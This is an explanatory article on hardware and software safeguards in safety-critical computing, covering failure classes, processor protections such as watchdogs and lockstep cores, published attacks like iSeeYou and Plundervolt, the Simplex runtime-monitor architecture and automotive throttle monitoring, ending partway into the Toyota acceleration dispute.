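# Hardware and software controls in safety-critical computing, inside and outside the system they guard

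## What inside, outside, hardware and software mean

A safety-critical computer is one whose failure can injure or kill people. These computers set radiation doses in hospitals, run chemical plants, keep trains apart and fly aircraft. Engineers restrain them with controls. A control is anything that prevents a dangerous action or limits its effects, such as a line of code that rejects an impossible dose, a switch that stops a motor when someone opens a guard, or a spring-loaded valve that releases steam.

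A control may be inside or outside the system it restrains, and it may be hardware or software. These two distinctions are separate, since a chip can be inside the system it guards and a program on another computer can check that system from outside. People often merge them, using "hardware" to mean "independent" and "software" to mean "built in". The terms must be clear before anyone can answer whether safety-critical computing normally includes a hardware override, meaning a physical action that takes effect whatever the computer commands.

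### The control loop and the safe state

Automatic control runs in a loop. A sensor measures something about the equipment, such as its temperature. The logic compares the reading with a target and works out a response, and an actuator carries it out by moving a valve or closing an electrical contact. The logic need not be a computer. *Control systems*, guidance on major-hazard plants from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, lists relays and pneumatic devices alongside programmable controllers and PCs.

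One example is an electrically heated pressure tank. A small computer reads a temperature sensor in the water and opens or closes a contactor, a heavy-duty relay that carries the heater's current. The program holds the water at 120 °C, where the steam pressure is about 2 bar. If the heater stays on, the pressure rises much faster than the temperature, reaching about 10 bar at 180 °C. Espresso boilers and bench-top autoclaves are tanks of this sort. The insurer Munich Re reports that HSE-funded experiments on small steam vessels found that overheating or excess pressure could burst them explosively, throwing out fragments and scalding steam.

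The general international standard in this field is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector* (Fowler, 2022) sets out its vocabulary. The tank and heater are the "equipment under control", and the sensor, computer and contactor form the control system. A safety function achieves or maintains a safe state with respect to a specific hazardous event. For the tank, the event is a burst and the safe state is a heater without power. Cutting the power is enough, because the water then cools by itself. HSE separates protective actions that only isolate a plant or remove its power from actions that must continue, such as emergency cooling. Continuing actions depend heavily on supplies of electricity, air or water.

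According to a note in IEC 61508, either the control system itself or a separate and independent system may perform a safety function, so the standard's definition allows a safeguard to be inside or outside the control system. HSE is stricter about ordinary process control systems. In a risk assessment, it counts their failure among the causes of an accident and does not count the systems as protection.

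### How safeguards fail

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Failures and Failure Classification*, explain how IEC 61508 classifies failures by cause. A random hardware failure occurs at an unpredictable time and results from wear or other degradation. For instance, the tank's contactor may weld itself shut. A systematic failure results from a mistake in specification, design, installation or operation. The mistake can go unnoticed for years, and it causes a failure whenever the right conditions arise until someone corrects it.

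Suppose the tank's program stores the temperature as a signed eight-bit number, which can't exceed 127. The program works at 120 °C. Then the contactor sticks for a minute, the water reaches 128 °C, the stored value wraps round to −128, and the program calls for full heat. A limit check in the same program, set to trip at 130 °C, never trips because the stored value can never reach 130.

Hardware is subject to such mistakes too. Lundteigen and Rausand's examples include a gas detector with its cover left on after commissioning and a valve fitted backwards. They also note that manufacturers' published failure rates cover mainly random faults, and that users often see higher rates in service. A reliability figure for a relay or a relief valve may therefore leave out much of what can go wrong with it.

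Failures differ in their effects too. A relief valve that jams shut has failed dangerously, and nobody may notice until the day the pressure rises. A relief valve that opens early has failed safely in IEC's sense: the café loses its steam and keeps its protection. That label is a little generous. Fowler treats wrong or untimely action by a safeguard as a new source of risk, and sums up the account in an equation:

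actual risk reduction = maximum risk reduction − loss from failures to act − risk from wrong action

The maximum is the amount of risk a faultless safeguard would remove, which may be less than all of it. A jet of steam across the counter at breakfast counts as a wrong action.

Installing two safeguards works well against failures to act that come from random faults. If each safeguard fails on one demand in a hundred, independently of the other, both fail together on one demand in ten thousand. But if one failure in ten is a common-cause failure, meaning that a single cause disables both safeguards at once, both fail together on roughly one demand in a thousand. A third copy exposed to the same cause would barely help.

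Duplicating a system also duplicates its systematic faults. A second tank computer with the same program would overflow at the same temperature. *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), guidance for reviewers at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), lists conditions that expose duplicate digital systems to common-cause failure: identical requirements or designs, identical copies of software, and unidentified dependencies. These dependencies can arise when systems share networks, controllers, power supplies or display stations. NRC staff also accept that nobody can fully test digital systems, apart from a few relatively simple designs, so a shared error may survive every test that the makers run.

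Independence and diversity are the usual defences. Two safeguards are independent if they share no part, data, power or access through which a single failure could disable both. HSE's list of things that systems may share extends beyond circuits to cable routes, maintenance procedures and maintenance staff. Diversity means building the safeguards differently, so that they are unlikely to contain the same error. It does nothing against random hardware faults, as HSE notes, but it helps against common causes. HSE gives relief valves as an example of different technology doing a different job, and a spring-loaded valve cannot fail from a numeric overflow. IEC is still refining its definitions, and the draft third edition, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), added entries on levels of independence and on artificial intelligence.

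### Where a control sits and what it consists of

John McDermid and colleagues at the University of York call a risk control intrinsic if it is part of the system it restrains. They call it extrinsic if it comes from a separate element, which can act without that system's cooperation.

Their examples show that the choice is not always free. A drone stalls when its wing no longer produces enough lift, typically because it is flying too slowly or its nose is too high. A separate device can enforce a stall limit by blocking any command that would take the drone past it, however the autopilot produced the command. With software that recommends drug doses for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the harm from a bad dose appears too late for an outside check to catch it, so the protection has to be in the dosing itself. An outside control of this kind works only if measurements can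 reveal the danger while there is still time to act. The tank easily meets that condition, since its temperature and pressure give warning before it bursts.

A safeguard for the tank can be inside or outside the system it restrains, and it can be hardware or software, which gives four kinds. The restrained system is the whole heating system, made up of the sensor, computer, contactor and heating element.

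| | Inside the heating system | Outside the heating system |
|---|---|---|
| **Software** | A limit check in the control program | A second computer that can cut the heater |
| **Hardware** | A heating element that physically cannot exceed a safe temperature | A thermal fuse or a relief valve |

The limit check may take only one line of code, but it depends on everything around it, as the overflow showed. A self-limiting element can use a ceramic whose electrical resistance rises steeply above a certain temperature. As the ceramic warms, the current falls, and the element settles at a temperature set by its material, without a separate sensor or program.

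The second computer has its own sensor and program, and ideally its own contactor in the heater's supply, so that it can cut the power whatever the first computer commands. A thermal fuse also cuts the power, using a pellet or alloy that melts at a set temperature and permanently breaks the circuit. The relief valve does not act on the heater. A spring holds a disc over an opening in the tank, and when the pressure overcomes the spring, the disc lifts and steam escapes. Anyone who takes "hardware" to mean "outside" will overlook two of the four cases in the grid, the self-limiting element and the second computer.

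Whether a safeguard is "outside" a system depends on where one draws the system's boundary, so calling it external means little without naming what it is external to. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) gives the example of an automated production line whose output a human inspector checks. One can describe the line and the inspector as two systems, with the inspector supervising from outside, or as a single system that includes a human. Manheim and Homewood regard the choice as a management decision with practical consequences. The same applies to the tank. If the boundary encloses only the control program, the self-limiting element is outside, because it acts independently of the program. If the boundary encloses the whole appliance, as a café owner would draw it, the thermal fuse is inside.

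Writers on AI also use the York terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" in a different sense. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, uses "intrinsic" for an AI system's capabilities and propensities, and "extrinsic" for levers that do not work on the model itself.

### The range of things called hardware

Relays are among the simplest hardware controls. A relay is a coil and a set of contacts, and an engineer with a wiring diagram can trace what a small relay circuit will do. Engineers call a safeguard hardwired if it works through fixed wiring, relays or analogue circuits and contains no stored program.

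Fixed silicon is harder to inspect. The factory builds the logic into the chip and nobody can change it afterwards, but a complex chip can still have a design error that appears in every copy. For example, Intel's 1993 Pentium processor got certain divisions slightly wrong because a table in the chip lacked a few entries.

The distinction between hardware and software is less clear for programmable hardware. A field-programmable gate array is a chip that leaves the factory as a grid of logic blocks with no assigned function. An engineer describes the desired circuit in a hardware description language, which looks much like a programming language, and software tools translate the description and load the result into the chip. The finished circuit need not step through instructions as a processor does, but an error in the description is copied into every chip that receives it. Firmware is even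 closer to ordinary software. It is a program that the manufacturer stores inside a device such as a sensor or a motor drive, and the owner may not know it is there.

NRC staff count firmware, and logic written in hardware description languages, as software. This classification makes sense if the problem is a design error shared by all copies, and it affects which reactor systems need a solution to that problem. The NRC's definition of common-cause failure also includes hidden design defects in active hardware components.

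Even the tank's contactor may be more complex than it looks, because modern motor control centres can receive switching commands as digital messages. HSE warns that this brings a significant risk of systematic failures that are hard to predict, and considers it normally practicable to run the trip signal directly to the final contactor instead. For smart sensors, HSE suggests, as one option, using them in a non-smart mode, with a plain analogue output and no remote setting. Buyers therefore still have to ask whether a safeguard described as "in hardware" contains a stored program or loadable logic.

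### "Intrinsically safe" and "inherently safer"

The established term "intrinsically safe" sounds like "intrinsic control" but means something else. Electrical equipment is intrinsically safe if its circuits carry too little energy, even with a fault, to ignite a flammable atmosphere. The term is used in places such as refineries and mines. The protection often relies on a barrier outside the hazardous area that limits voltage and current, so the safety of an "intrinsically safe" instrument may depend on a device some distance away.

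Inherently safer design is an idea from chemical engineering. The designer tries to avoid a hazard altogether by using less of a dangerous material, choosing a safer one, or limiting the energy available. Kletz, in *Inherently Safer Plants*, contrasts this with the usual procedure of identifying hazards and then adding equipment to control them. His slogan for using less is "what you don't have, can't leak". One of his examples resembles the self-limiting heater. If waterworks adjust the acidity of drinking water with carbon dioxide instead of sulphuric acid, nobody can overdose the water, because the excess gas does not dissolve.

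*Inherently Safer Design* (Hendershot, 2004) sorts safety measures into four types. Inherent measures remove or reduce the hazard. Passive measures contain it without sensing or moving. For example, a vessel built for 200 pounds per square inch can hold a reaction that reaches at most 120. Active measures detect a condition and respond to it, and procedural measures rely on people. Hendershot says reliability usually declines in that order. Kletz warns against treating passive measures as inherent. Fire insulation needs nobody to switch it on, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and forget to put it back.

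If the job allowed it, heating the water in an open vessel would be the inherently safer choice, because no pressure could build up. A thicker tank wall would be a passive control. The relief valve is an active control, even though it contains no electronics, because it has to respond and move. The limit check in the control program is also active, and although it is intrinsic in the York sense, it is not inherently safe.

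### Four questions to put to any safeguard

A safeguard can be hardware, or sit outside the system it guards, and still fail when needed. Computer security offers a more useful test. In 1972 a panel under contract to the US Air Force studied how people with different security clearances could share one computer when some of them might be hostile. Its report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), recommends a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may do. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, must always operate, with no route around it, and must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Anderson defines it as a combination of hardware and software, so these conditions do not depend on whether a safeguard is one or the other.

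Anderson applied the conditions to the Honeywell HIS 635 computer, which failed them. A hardware circuit called a bounds register confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs had to call on the operating system to read or write files, and most of the operating system ran in a mode that suspended the bounds check, so there was a way around the hardware protection. Even if the operating system was counted as part of the protective mechanism, its 200,000 or 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyze completely. The system also failed the condition on tampering, because test teams had already broken into it several times.

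A fault in a heating program can do what an intruder does, for example by overwriting the stored limit. Anderson's conditions therefore carry over to safety as three questions: can the guarded system bypass the safeguard, can it alter the safeguard, and is the safeguard simple enough to verify? A fourth question, what the safeguard and the guarded system share, has to come from safety engineering, because Anderson assumed hardware that either worked properly or tolerated its own faults.

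| Safeguard on the tank | Can the heating program bypass it? | Can the program alter it? | Is it simple enough to verify? | What do they share? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit check in the program | Yes, if the program hangs or skips the check | Yes, both use the same memory | Only along with the rest of the program | Sensor, processor, power, contactor |
| Self-limiting element | No | No | Yes, by heating it and measuring | The element itself |
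| Second computer | Not if it has its own contactor | Not without a data link or shared memory | If its program stays short | Possibly sensor, power supply or programmers |
| Thermal fuse or relief valve | No | No | Largely, though testing a fuse destroys it | The tank, the water, the maintenance crew |

The answers for the second computer depend on details that a block diagram may leave out. Even if it has a separate sensor and a program written by a different team, one welded contact defeats both computers if they switch the heater through the same contactor. HSE observes that actuators are frequently the most unreliable part of a trip. The relief valve needs no contactor, electricity or code, but it is exposed to the same water as the temperature sensor, and limescale from hard water can coat the sensor and clog the valve.

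## Protection built into the processor

Many processors contain hardware that can stop a bug from overwriting the tank's stored limit, and hardware that detects a stalled program or a faulty calculation. This hardware is inside the computer it protects, so its value depends largely on what software can do to it. In two well-documented cases, involving a laptop's camera light and a processor's supply voltage, software could do more than the designers intended.

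### Memory protection and privilege levels

Suppose the tank's computer also runs a program that displays the temperature on a small screen. Both programs keep their data in the same memory, so a bug in the display program could overwrite the 130 °C limit with a pixel value. Memory protection prevents this in four steps.

1. The display program tries to write to an address in memory.
2. A circuit in the processor looks the address up in a table. Larger processors divide memory into pages, commonly of 4,096 bytes, and the table shows whether the running program may read each page, write to it or run instructions from it. Small processors often make do with a handful of regions.
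3. If the table allows the write, it goes ahead.
4. If the table forbids the write, the processor abandons it and raises a fault. It stops running the display program and jumps to a routine in the operating system, which usually shuts the program down or restarts it.

The display program can't skip the check, because the circuit applies it to every access. It can't edit the table either, because the processor has at least two privilege levels. Ordinary programs run at the lower level, where trying to change the table raises a fault. The kernel, the core of the operating system, runs at the higher level and sets up the table.

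The hardware enforces rules that software sets. A bug in the kernel, or an intruder who gains the kernel's privileges, can give the display program access to the control program's memory. By Anderson's conditions, the check is tamper-proof against the display program but not against the kernel. Some small controllers run all their code at the higher privilege level, so any part of the software can change the rules.

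The protection is also coarse. If the control program stores its last ten temperature readings just before the limit in memory, a bug that writes an eleventh reading will overwrite the limit, and the table will allow it because the program owns that memory. Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by security researchers at Cambridge, lists this coarseness among the reasons memory errors remain a major source of security vulnerabilities.

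### Bounds on every pointer

CHERI, a processor technology that researchers at Cambridge and SRI International have developed since 2010, applies the check to individual pieces of data. Programs find data through pointers. An ordinary pointer is only an address, so a program can add one to it and get another usable address. A CHERI pointer also carries the bounds of the memory it may reach, what the program may do there, and a hidden tag that marks it as genuine. A pointer assembled from ordinary numbers lacks the tag, and the processor will not use it. Programs can narrow a pointer's bounds but cannot widen them. The same rule applies in CHERIoT, a version for small devices that began at Microsoft. In the example, the pointer to the list of readings covers ten entries, so the eleventh write raises a fault and does not overwrite the limit.

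The kernel must use these pointers too. Software still hands out authority, starting with the code that runs at startup, but no program can pass on more than it received. The Cambridge researchers have also mathematically proved security properties of a full-scale CHERI design, which helps with Anderson's requirement that people be able to analyse a protective mechanism completely.

CHERI would not have prevented the tank's overflow, because the program was allowed to write to the variable concerned and no pointer went outside its bounds. When CHERI does catch an error, the program typically stops, so the designer must still make sure that the heater turns off.

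Few machines use CHERI yet. The CHERIoT project released version 1.0 of its specification in November 2025, and SCI Semiconductor had its first chips back from the factory by March 2026, as its co-founder announced in CHERIoT's *ICENI on a development board* (2026). In November 2025 the British government's research funding agency announced £21 million to support the move to industry, according to the CHERI Research Centre at Cambridge. But CHERI Alliance's *CHERI Adoption Global Ecosystem Assessment Q1 2026* (2026) found most activity still at the stage of evaluation, prototypes and early pilots. The obstacles it lists include a shortage of production chips and gaps in certification. The certification gaps are a particular problem for makers of safety-critical equipment. *CHERI adoption and diffusion research*, published by the British government, adds that private companies have little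 incentive to push for the feature in a chip design.

### Watchdog timers

A program can also get stuck without touching any forbidden memory, for example while waiting for a sensor that never replies. Watchdog timers deal with this using a counter that the program must restart, or "kick", at regular intervals. If the count runs out, the watchdog resets the processor and the program starts again from the beginning.

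The watchdog's counter needs its own clock, since a failure of the processor's clock would otherwise stop both the processor and the counter. In the microcontroller that Microchip's *22.1 Overview* describes, the watchdog runs from a separate clock and can still reset the chip if the main clocks fail. It also has a window mode, in which a kick that comes too early causes a reset, as a late one does. An early kick can mean that an error has caused the program to run a shortened loop.

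A robot arm illustrates the timing better than the tank, which takes minutes to overheat. Suppose a processor reads the arm's position every 10 ms, corrects the motor current and kicks the watchdog. The watchdog's window opens 8 ms after the previous kick and closes at 12 ms. If the corrections stop, the arm can hit someone 50 ms after the last correction.

| What happens after a good kick | Next kick | Response of the watchdog | Time left before the arm can hit someone |
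|---|---|---|---|
| The loop runs normally | 10 ms | Starts a new count | No danger |
| The loop hangs | Never | Resets the processor at 12 ms | 38 ms |
| An error skips most of the loop | 3 ms | Resets the processor at 3 ms | 47 ms |
| The loop hangs, but a timer interrupt keeps kicking | 10 ms | Starts a new count | None, because no reset ever comes |

A reset does not by itself stop the arm. The output pins of many microcontrollers go dead during a reset, so the designer has to build the motor's drive circuit to turn the motor off when that happens. If a relay then takes 20 ms to open, the motor loses power 32 ms after the last correction, and the arm has 18 ms to come to rest. If the design instead relies on the restarted program to brake the arm, and the program takes 100 ms to start, braking will begin too late to keep the arm from hitting someone, even though the watchdog worked correctly.

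The window also determines how accurate the watchdog's clock must be. If the clock runs 20% fast, the 12 ms limit arrives after 10 ms of real time. If it runs 20% slow, the window doesn't open until 10 ms. Any larger error makes the watchdog reset a healthy program. A narrower window would catch smaller timing faults, but it would need a more accurate clock and a loop with more consistent timing.

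The last row of the table shows the classic mistake of kicking the watchdog from a timer interrupt. An interrupt is a signal that makes the processor leave its current work, run a short routine and then return. A timer on the chip can raise one every 10 ms regardless of what the main program is doing, so its routine seems a convenient place to put the kick. But if the main loop hangs, the interrupts and the kicks continue. The window doesn't detect the hang either, because the kicks still arrive on time.

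A blog post on embedded software, *proper watchdog timer use* (2014), calls this bad practice and warns that it creates a false sense of security. But NetBurner, which makes processor modules, describes a similar approach, a higher-priority task driven by a timer, as the "most common method" of kicking the watchdog. This approach has the same flaw unless the task first checks that the other tasks are alive.

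The usual remedy is to give every task a flag, which the task sets each time it finishes its work. A checking routine resets the watchdog only if all the flags are set, and then clears them. The lowest-priority task runs whenever no other task is ready to run, even if that is because a more important task has stopped working, so monitoring it alone is not enough.

Runaway software might also switch the watchdog off. Some chips prevent this by locking the watchdog's settings once it starts, as does the Nordic nRF52840, the example used in Memfault's *A Guide to Watchdog Timers for Embedded Systems*. On others the designer has to choose. Microchip's *11 WWDT* lists modes in which the watchdog is always on, always off or under software control, so the same chip can give quite different protection in two products. Some watchdogs lock their settings only when the program writes them, so All About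 Circuits advises programmers to write the settings even when they want the default values.

In Compliance's *Implementing Robust Watchdog Timers for Embedded Systems* explains that early watchdogs were separate chips next to the processor. Many processors now have one built in, which saves a part, but damage to the chip or its power supply can then disable both processor and watchdog. An ordinary watchdog, separate or built in, checks only timing, so the tank program that overflows would still kick it on time while calling for full heat.

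### Lockstep cores

Radiation, wear or a brief electrical disturbance can make a processor calculate wrongly without affecting its timing. Lockstep cores are meant to catch these errors. A core is the part of a chip that carries out instructions. In a lockstep pair, two cores receive the same instructions and data, and a circuit called a comparator checks that their outputs match. One core controls the machine, and the other is used only for this check.

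Designers often run the second core a cycle or two behind the first and delay the first core's outputs by the same amount before comparing them with the second's. A disturbance then hits the two cores at different points in the program, so it is less likely to produce the same error in both. The comparator can flag a wrong output within a few clock cycles, each lasting 10 nanoseconds at 100 MHz, whereas the robot arm's watchdog may need 12 milliseconds to detect a hang.

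Suppose a particle of radiation flips one bit in the first core and turns a temperature of 120 into 56. The second core still has 120, so the comparator raises an alarm. The comparator cannot determine which core is right, so the usual response is to reset the processor or put the machine into its safe state. A third core would allow a majority vote but would use more silicon and power.

Lockstep is no better than any other pair of identical systems at catching a bug such as the overflow. Both cores output the same incorrect command for full heat, so the comparator detects no mismatch. Lockstep also does not protect against a bad sensor reading, which both cores receive, or a welded contactor.

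### The camera light that software could turn off

Software openly controls memory protection, but a camera light's wiring seems to put it beyond software's control. Apple computers of the mid-2000s had a green light that came on when the built-in camera was recording. The designers had connected it to the signal that put the image sensor on standby. Turning off the light also put the sensor on standby, so it seemed that no program could record with the light off. The circuit was a hardware interlock, which safety engineers also rely on, though a failure here would threaten privacy rather than life.

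*iSeeYou* (Brocker and Checkoway, 2014) showed that an ordinary program, without administrator rights, could record video on these machines with the light off. The result applied to models made until roughly 2008. The wire between the light and the standby signal worked throughout, but the protection also required the sensor to obey that signal, and the camera's firmware could change the setting that made it do so. The protection also depended on the firmware being genuine, but the camera would accept a replacement from any ordinary program allowed to send it USB commands.

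Safer firmware would not have helped, because the camera's controller chip handled requests to load new firmware itself, and the existing firmware could not block them. Brocker and Checkoway therefore wrote an addition to the operating system that blocked such requests. It stopped ordinary programs but not those with root privileges, which give full control of the operating system. For a complete fix, they recommended new hardware, such as a single control line that powers both the sensor and the light. They warned that designers who drove the light from certain other sensor signals without care would repeat the original mistake, because software can often change what those signals mean.

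Apple's current support page, *Don't close your MacBook, MacBook Air, or MacBook Pro with a cover*, states that the camera can't activate without its light. The only detailed account of the redesign comes from a weak source, a pseudonymous Hacker News commenter called axoltl who claimed to have been Apple's security architect for the feature. According to axoltl, in MacBooks made after 2014 a custom power chip turns on the light whenever the sensor has power and keeps it on for at least three seconds, with no firmware involved. Another commenter objected that no outside researcher had confirmed this by examining the hardware, and axoltl agreed that readers had no reason to take it on trust. Thinkst's *Lights Out* (2024) records a conference talk about a weakness like Apple's earlier one in a few older ThinkPads.

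Apple's MacBook Neo, released in 2026, has no separate camera light and instead draws a green dot on the screen. The risk is that software with enough privileges might paint over the dot. Apple's *Mac on-screen camera indicator light* describes a combination of software and dedicated silicon designed to prevent even software with kernel privileges from using the camera without showing the dot. Guilherme Rambo, a developer quoted in Daring Fireball's *Apple Exclaves and the Secure Design of the MacBook Neo's On-Screen Camera* (2026), explains that the code for the dot runs on a small, isolated operating system and draws directly to the screen hardware. He considers it "almost as secure as the hardware indicator light". Neither account reports an attempt to defeat the design. If they are right, the dot is harder to suppress than a hard-wired camera light was in 2008.

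### Voltage as a way round protection

Processors save energy by lowering their supply voltage when they can. The power a chip uses for switching is proportional to its clock frequency times the square of its voltage, so a 10% cut in voltage saves about 19%. But at any given frequency, the circuits stop working correctly below a certain voltage. Many Intel processors let privileged software adjust the voltage through a setting that Intel had not documented.

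The same processors offered a protection called SGX, meant to hold even against privileged software. A program could run in an enclave, an area of memory that the processor encrypted and checked for tampering, so that the operating system could neither read it nor change it unnoticed. Murdock, Oswald and colleagues found in *Plundervolt* that privileged software could lower the voltage far enough to cause errors in some calculations inside an enclave while the rest of the computer kept working. In their tests, multiplications failed but additions did not. The tampering check missed the errors because they arose inside the processor, before the results reached memory.

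SGX depended on correct arithmetic, which depended on the processor's voltage, and the software that SGX was meant to keep out could change that voltage. Murdock and colleagues reported the flaw to Intel in June 2019. Intel repaired this hardware protection with two software updates. One, to the computer's start-up firmware, disabled the voltage setting. The other, to the processor's microcode, a layer of changeable instructions inside the chip, let remote users of an enclave check that the setting was off.

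Murdock and colleagues worried that other controls over power or clock speed might allow the same attack. They considered allowing only safe voltages, but the safe level varied with frequency and temperature, and even between chips of the same model. It can also shift as a chip ages. The fix also doesn't protect against someone who can open the computer. *VoltPillager* describes a cheap device that caused errors in enclaves again by sending its own messages to the voltage regulator on the motherboard.

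*Plundervolt* also proposes running the enclave's code on two cores and halting if the results differ, which resembles lockstep. This works only if the same error is unlikely to occur twice. On the machines that Murdock and colleagues tested, all the cores shared one voltage supply, and in one set-up a faulty multiplication always came out wrong in the same way. Two cores on a low supply might therefore produce the same wrong answer. Lockstep designers have reason to treat a shared supply as a possible common cause of failure and to monitor the voltage separately. The tank's limit check contains no secrets, but it also depends on the processor doing arithmetic correctly.

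### Controls that no software can change

No software can reverse a setting made with a one-time fuse, a tiny link inside a chip that the manufacturer can break with a pulse of current. The chip reads the link as a 0 or a 1, depending on whether it is broken. Manufacturers use fuses to disable a chip's test and debugging connection, and to store a fingerprint of the cryptographic key that must have signed any firmware the chip accepts. A controller that checked signatures this way could have kept the replacement firmware out of the MacBook camera.

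Permanence has drawbacks. A manufacturer who blows the wrong fuse has to scrap the chip, and one who loses the signing key can never update the product. A fuse also only stores a value, and other circuits or programs have to act on it. If the tank's maker fixed the 130 °C limit in fuses, no stray write could change it, but the overflowing program would still compare that limit with −128 and keep heating.

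A hardware disconnect avoids this dependence on a program because it acts directly on the thing it controls. Apple's *Hardware microphone disconnect* describes one in the company's recent laptops. When the lid closes, a sensor sends a signal through a small logic circuit that nobody can reprogram. Depending on the model, the circuit then disables either the microphone's data lines or an input that the microphone needs to work, such as its clock. The design is meant to prevent even the operating system's kernel and the machine's firmware from using the microphone while the lid is closed. Changing the lid sensor's settings might have bypassed the disconnect, as changing the image sensor's settings bypassed the camera light, but where a sensor needs calibration, Apple permanently locks its sensitive settings in the factory.

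The circuit protects only a closed laptop. Once the lid is open, software controls when the microphone is used. The circuit may take up to 500 ms to act. This delay matters little for a conversation but would be ten times too long for the robot arm.

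## A separate computer that monitors and takes over

None of the processor hardware described so far would have caught the overflow in the tank's program. Catching such an error requires comparing the state of the equipment with a limit. A monitor does this from outside the control program and can block or replace the program's commands. Most monitors are software and can have bugs too. But cutting the power at 130 °C is much easier than holding the water at 120 °C, so the monitor's program can be short enough to check thoroughly.

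### A simple controller behind a capable one

Lui Sha and colleagues devised the Simplex architecture in the 1990s so that engineers could try new control software on equipment that might do damage. A capable controller that is too complex to verify normally runs the equipment. A second, simpler controller performs less well, but engineers have verified that it is safe. A decision module monitors the equipment and selects which controller's commands reach the actuators.

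Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a program that sorts a list. Bubble sort is slow, but it is simple enough to prove correct. Suppose a team also has a much faster sorting program that it can't verify. The team lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any, and then checks the order in a single pass through the list. If the answer is wrong or late, bubble sort sorts the list instead, so the final list is always correct, however bad the fast program is.

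A controller's commands are harder to check, because often nobody knows whether 12% more throttle is the correct command at a given moment. Simplex instead checks whether the simple controller could still keep the system stable after the command, which is easier to determine. If it could, Simplex allows the command whether or not it is correct.

Sha's example of this design in service is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight-control software is complex and was new with the aircraft. The secondary software uses control laws that Boeing developed for the 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years by 2008. While the normal software is in control, the aircraft should stay within the conditions that the secondary software can handle. The untrusted part of a system can also be a person. Sha gives the example of a hospital patient who presses a button for more morphine, since the pump has to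 be safe whatever the patient does.

The case for a simple backup is partly about money. In a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Sha questioned the common belief that diverse software is robust. The argument takes the chance of completing a mission of length t without a failure to be e^(−λt), where λ is the failure rate. This standard formula also appears in *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, University of Illinois slides based on Sha's. In Sha's model, λ is proportional to the software's complexity and inversely proportional to the effort put into it. Suppose a team has ten units of effort, the full program has a complexity of 1, the simple backup has a complexity of 0.1, and the mission lasts one unit of time.

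| How the team spends its ten units | Failure rate of each program | Chance of a mission without system failure |
|---|---|---|
| One full program | 0.1 | 90.5% |
| Three full programs and a majority vote | 0.3 | 83.3% |
| One full program and one simple backup, five units each | 0.2 and 0.02 | 99.6% |

The three-program team does worst because each program gets only a third of the effort. The 99.6% figure overstates Simplex's reliability, since it assumes that the two programs fail independently and that the decision module takes no effort to build and never fails. The backup alone would still succeed 98% of the time, so the system does well even if the main program always fails. A backup nearly as complex as the main program would lose most of this advantage.

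### When to switch

The simple controller can rescue the equipment only from certain states, called the recoverable set. The decision module has to switch to the simple controller before the equipment leaves that set, because once something dangerous happens it is too late.

For example, a drone might be flying at 10 m/s towards the edge of its permitted area. The simple controller can brake at 5 m/s² after a 0.2-second delay. The drone covers 2 m during the delay and another 10 m while braking (the square of its speed divided by twice the deceleration). It therefore needs 12 m to stop, and at 10 m/s any position closer to the edge than that is outside the recoverable set. At 5 m/s it needs only 3.5 m, and at 20 m/s it needs 44 m. Because the distance needed depends on speed, a monitor that checked only the distance to the edge would have to assume the drone's top speed.

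A real monitor must take over more than 12 m from the edge. Suppose it checks the drone every 0.1 seconds, and the capable controller might accelerate at 5 m/s² until the brakes take hold. In the worst case, the drone accelerates for 0.3 seconds, moving 3.2 m closer to the edge and reaching 11.5 m/s. Braking from that speed takes another 13.2 m, so the monitor must take over about 16.5 m from the edge. Weather also affects the distance needed. If a tailwind cuts the deceleration to 4 m/s², a drone that begins the switch exactly 12 m from the edge, without accelerating, crosses it at about 4.5 m/s.

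A monitor can also intervene gradually. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) is an introduction to safety filters, which change a command only when safety requires it. A filter could cap the drone's speed at 10 m/s when it was 12 m from the edge and at 5 m/s when it was 3.5 m away, leaving the capable controller in charge of everything else. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) applies a mathematical form of this idea, the control barrier function, to an F-16 jet.

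For most machines nobody can write the recoverable set as a short formula, and verifying the backup in advance may be impractical. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) do the verification while the machine is running. Before a new command takes effect, the backup must produce a plan for getting to safety afterwards, and a checker tests the plan. If the plan passes, the system stores it and carries out the command; otherwise it follows the last plan that passed. This allows the backup to be of any complexity, but the checker needs an accurate model of the machine and must finish in time. Timing is a weak point across the field. In *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, Adhikary and Dey (2026) observe that existing methods for designing backup controllers don't set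 a deadline for correcting the machine's course.

### Three levels in an engine controller

Car engines have used monitors for decades. In a car with an electronic throttle, a computer reads the accelerator pedal and opens the throttle with a motor instead of a cable, so a software error could make the car surge. German carmakers agreed on a common three-level design for preventing this, known as the E-Gas monitoring concept.

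1. The first level runs the engine. It works out how much torque, or turning force, the driver wants and sets the throttle, fuel and ignition to match.
2. The second level is a separate, simpler program on the same processor. It calculates the most torque that the pedal position could justify and compares this with an estimate of what the engine is producing. If the engine produces too much, the second level cuts the power.
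3. The third level checks the processor. A separate chip keeps sending it test questions, and the processor must return the right answers at the right times. After repeated errors, the chip switches off the circuit that drives the throttle motor, and springs return the throttle to a nearly closed position.

The third level is stricter than an ordinary watchdog, which needs only a signal that the processor is running. But the separate chip, the only part on its own hardware, never checks the engine itself and has no information about how much torque the driver wants. If the first two levels contain the same mistake about the pedal, the processor can answer every question correctly while the car accelerates. The division of labour is still sensible, since the second level checks for errors in the engine program and the third checks for a processor too damaged to run the second.

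### The Toyota dispute

A long dispute over Toyota cars centered on this kind of independence. After complaints rose about cars accelerating by themselves, NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, asked NASA to examine Toyota's electronic throttle. In February 2011 the U.S. Department of Transportation announced that NASA had found no evidence that an electronic malfunction had caused large unintended accelerations. The known causes were mechanical. Pedals had stuck or become trapped.

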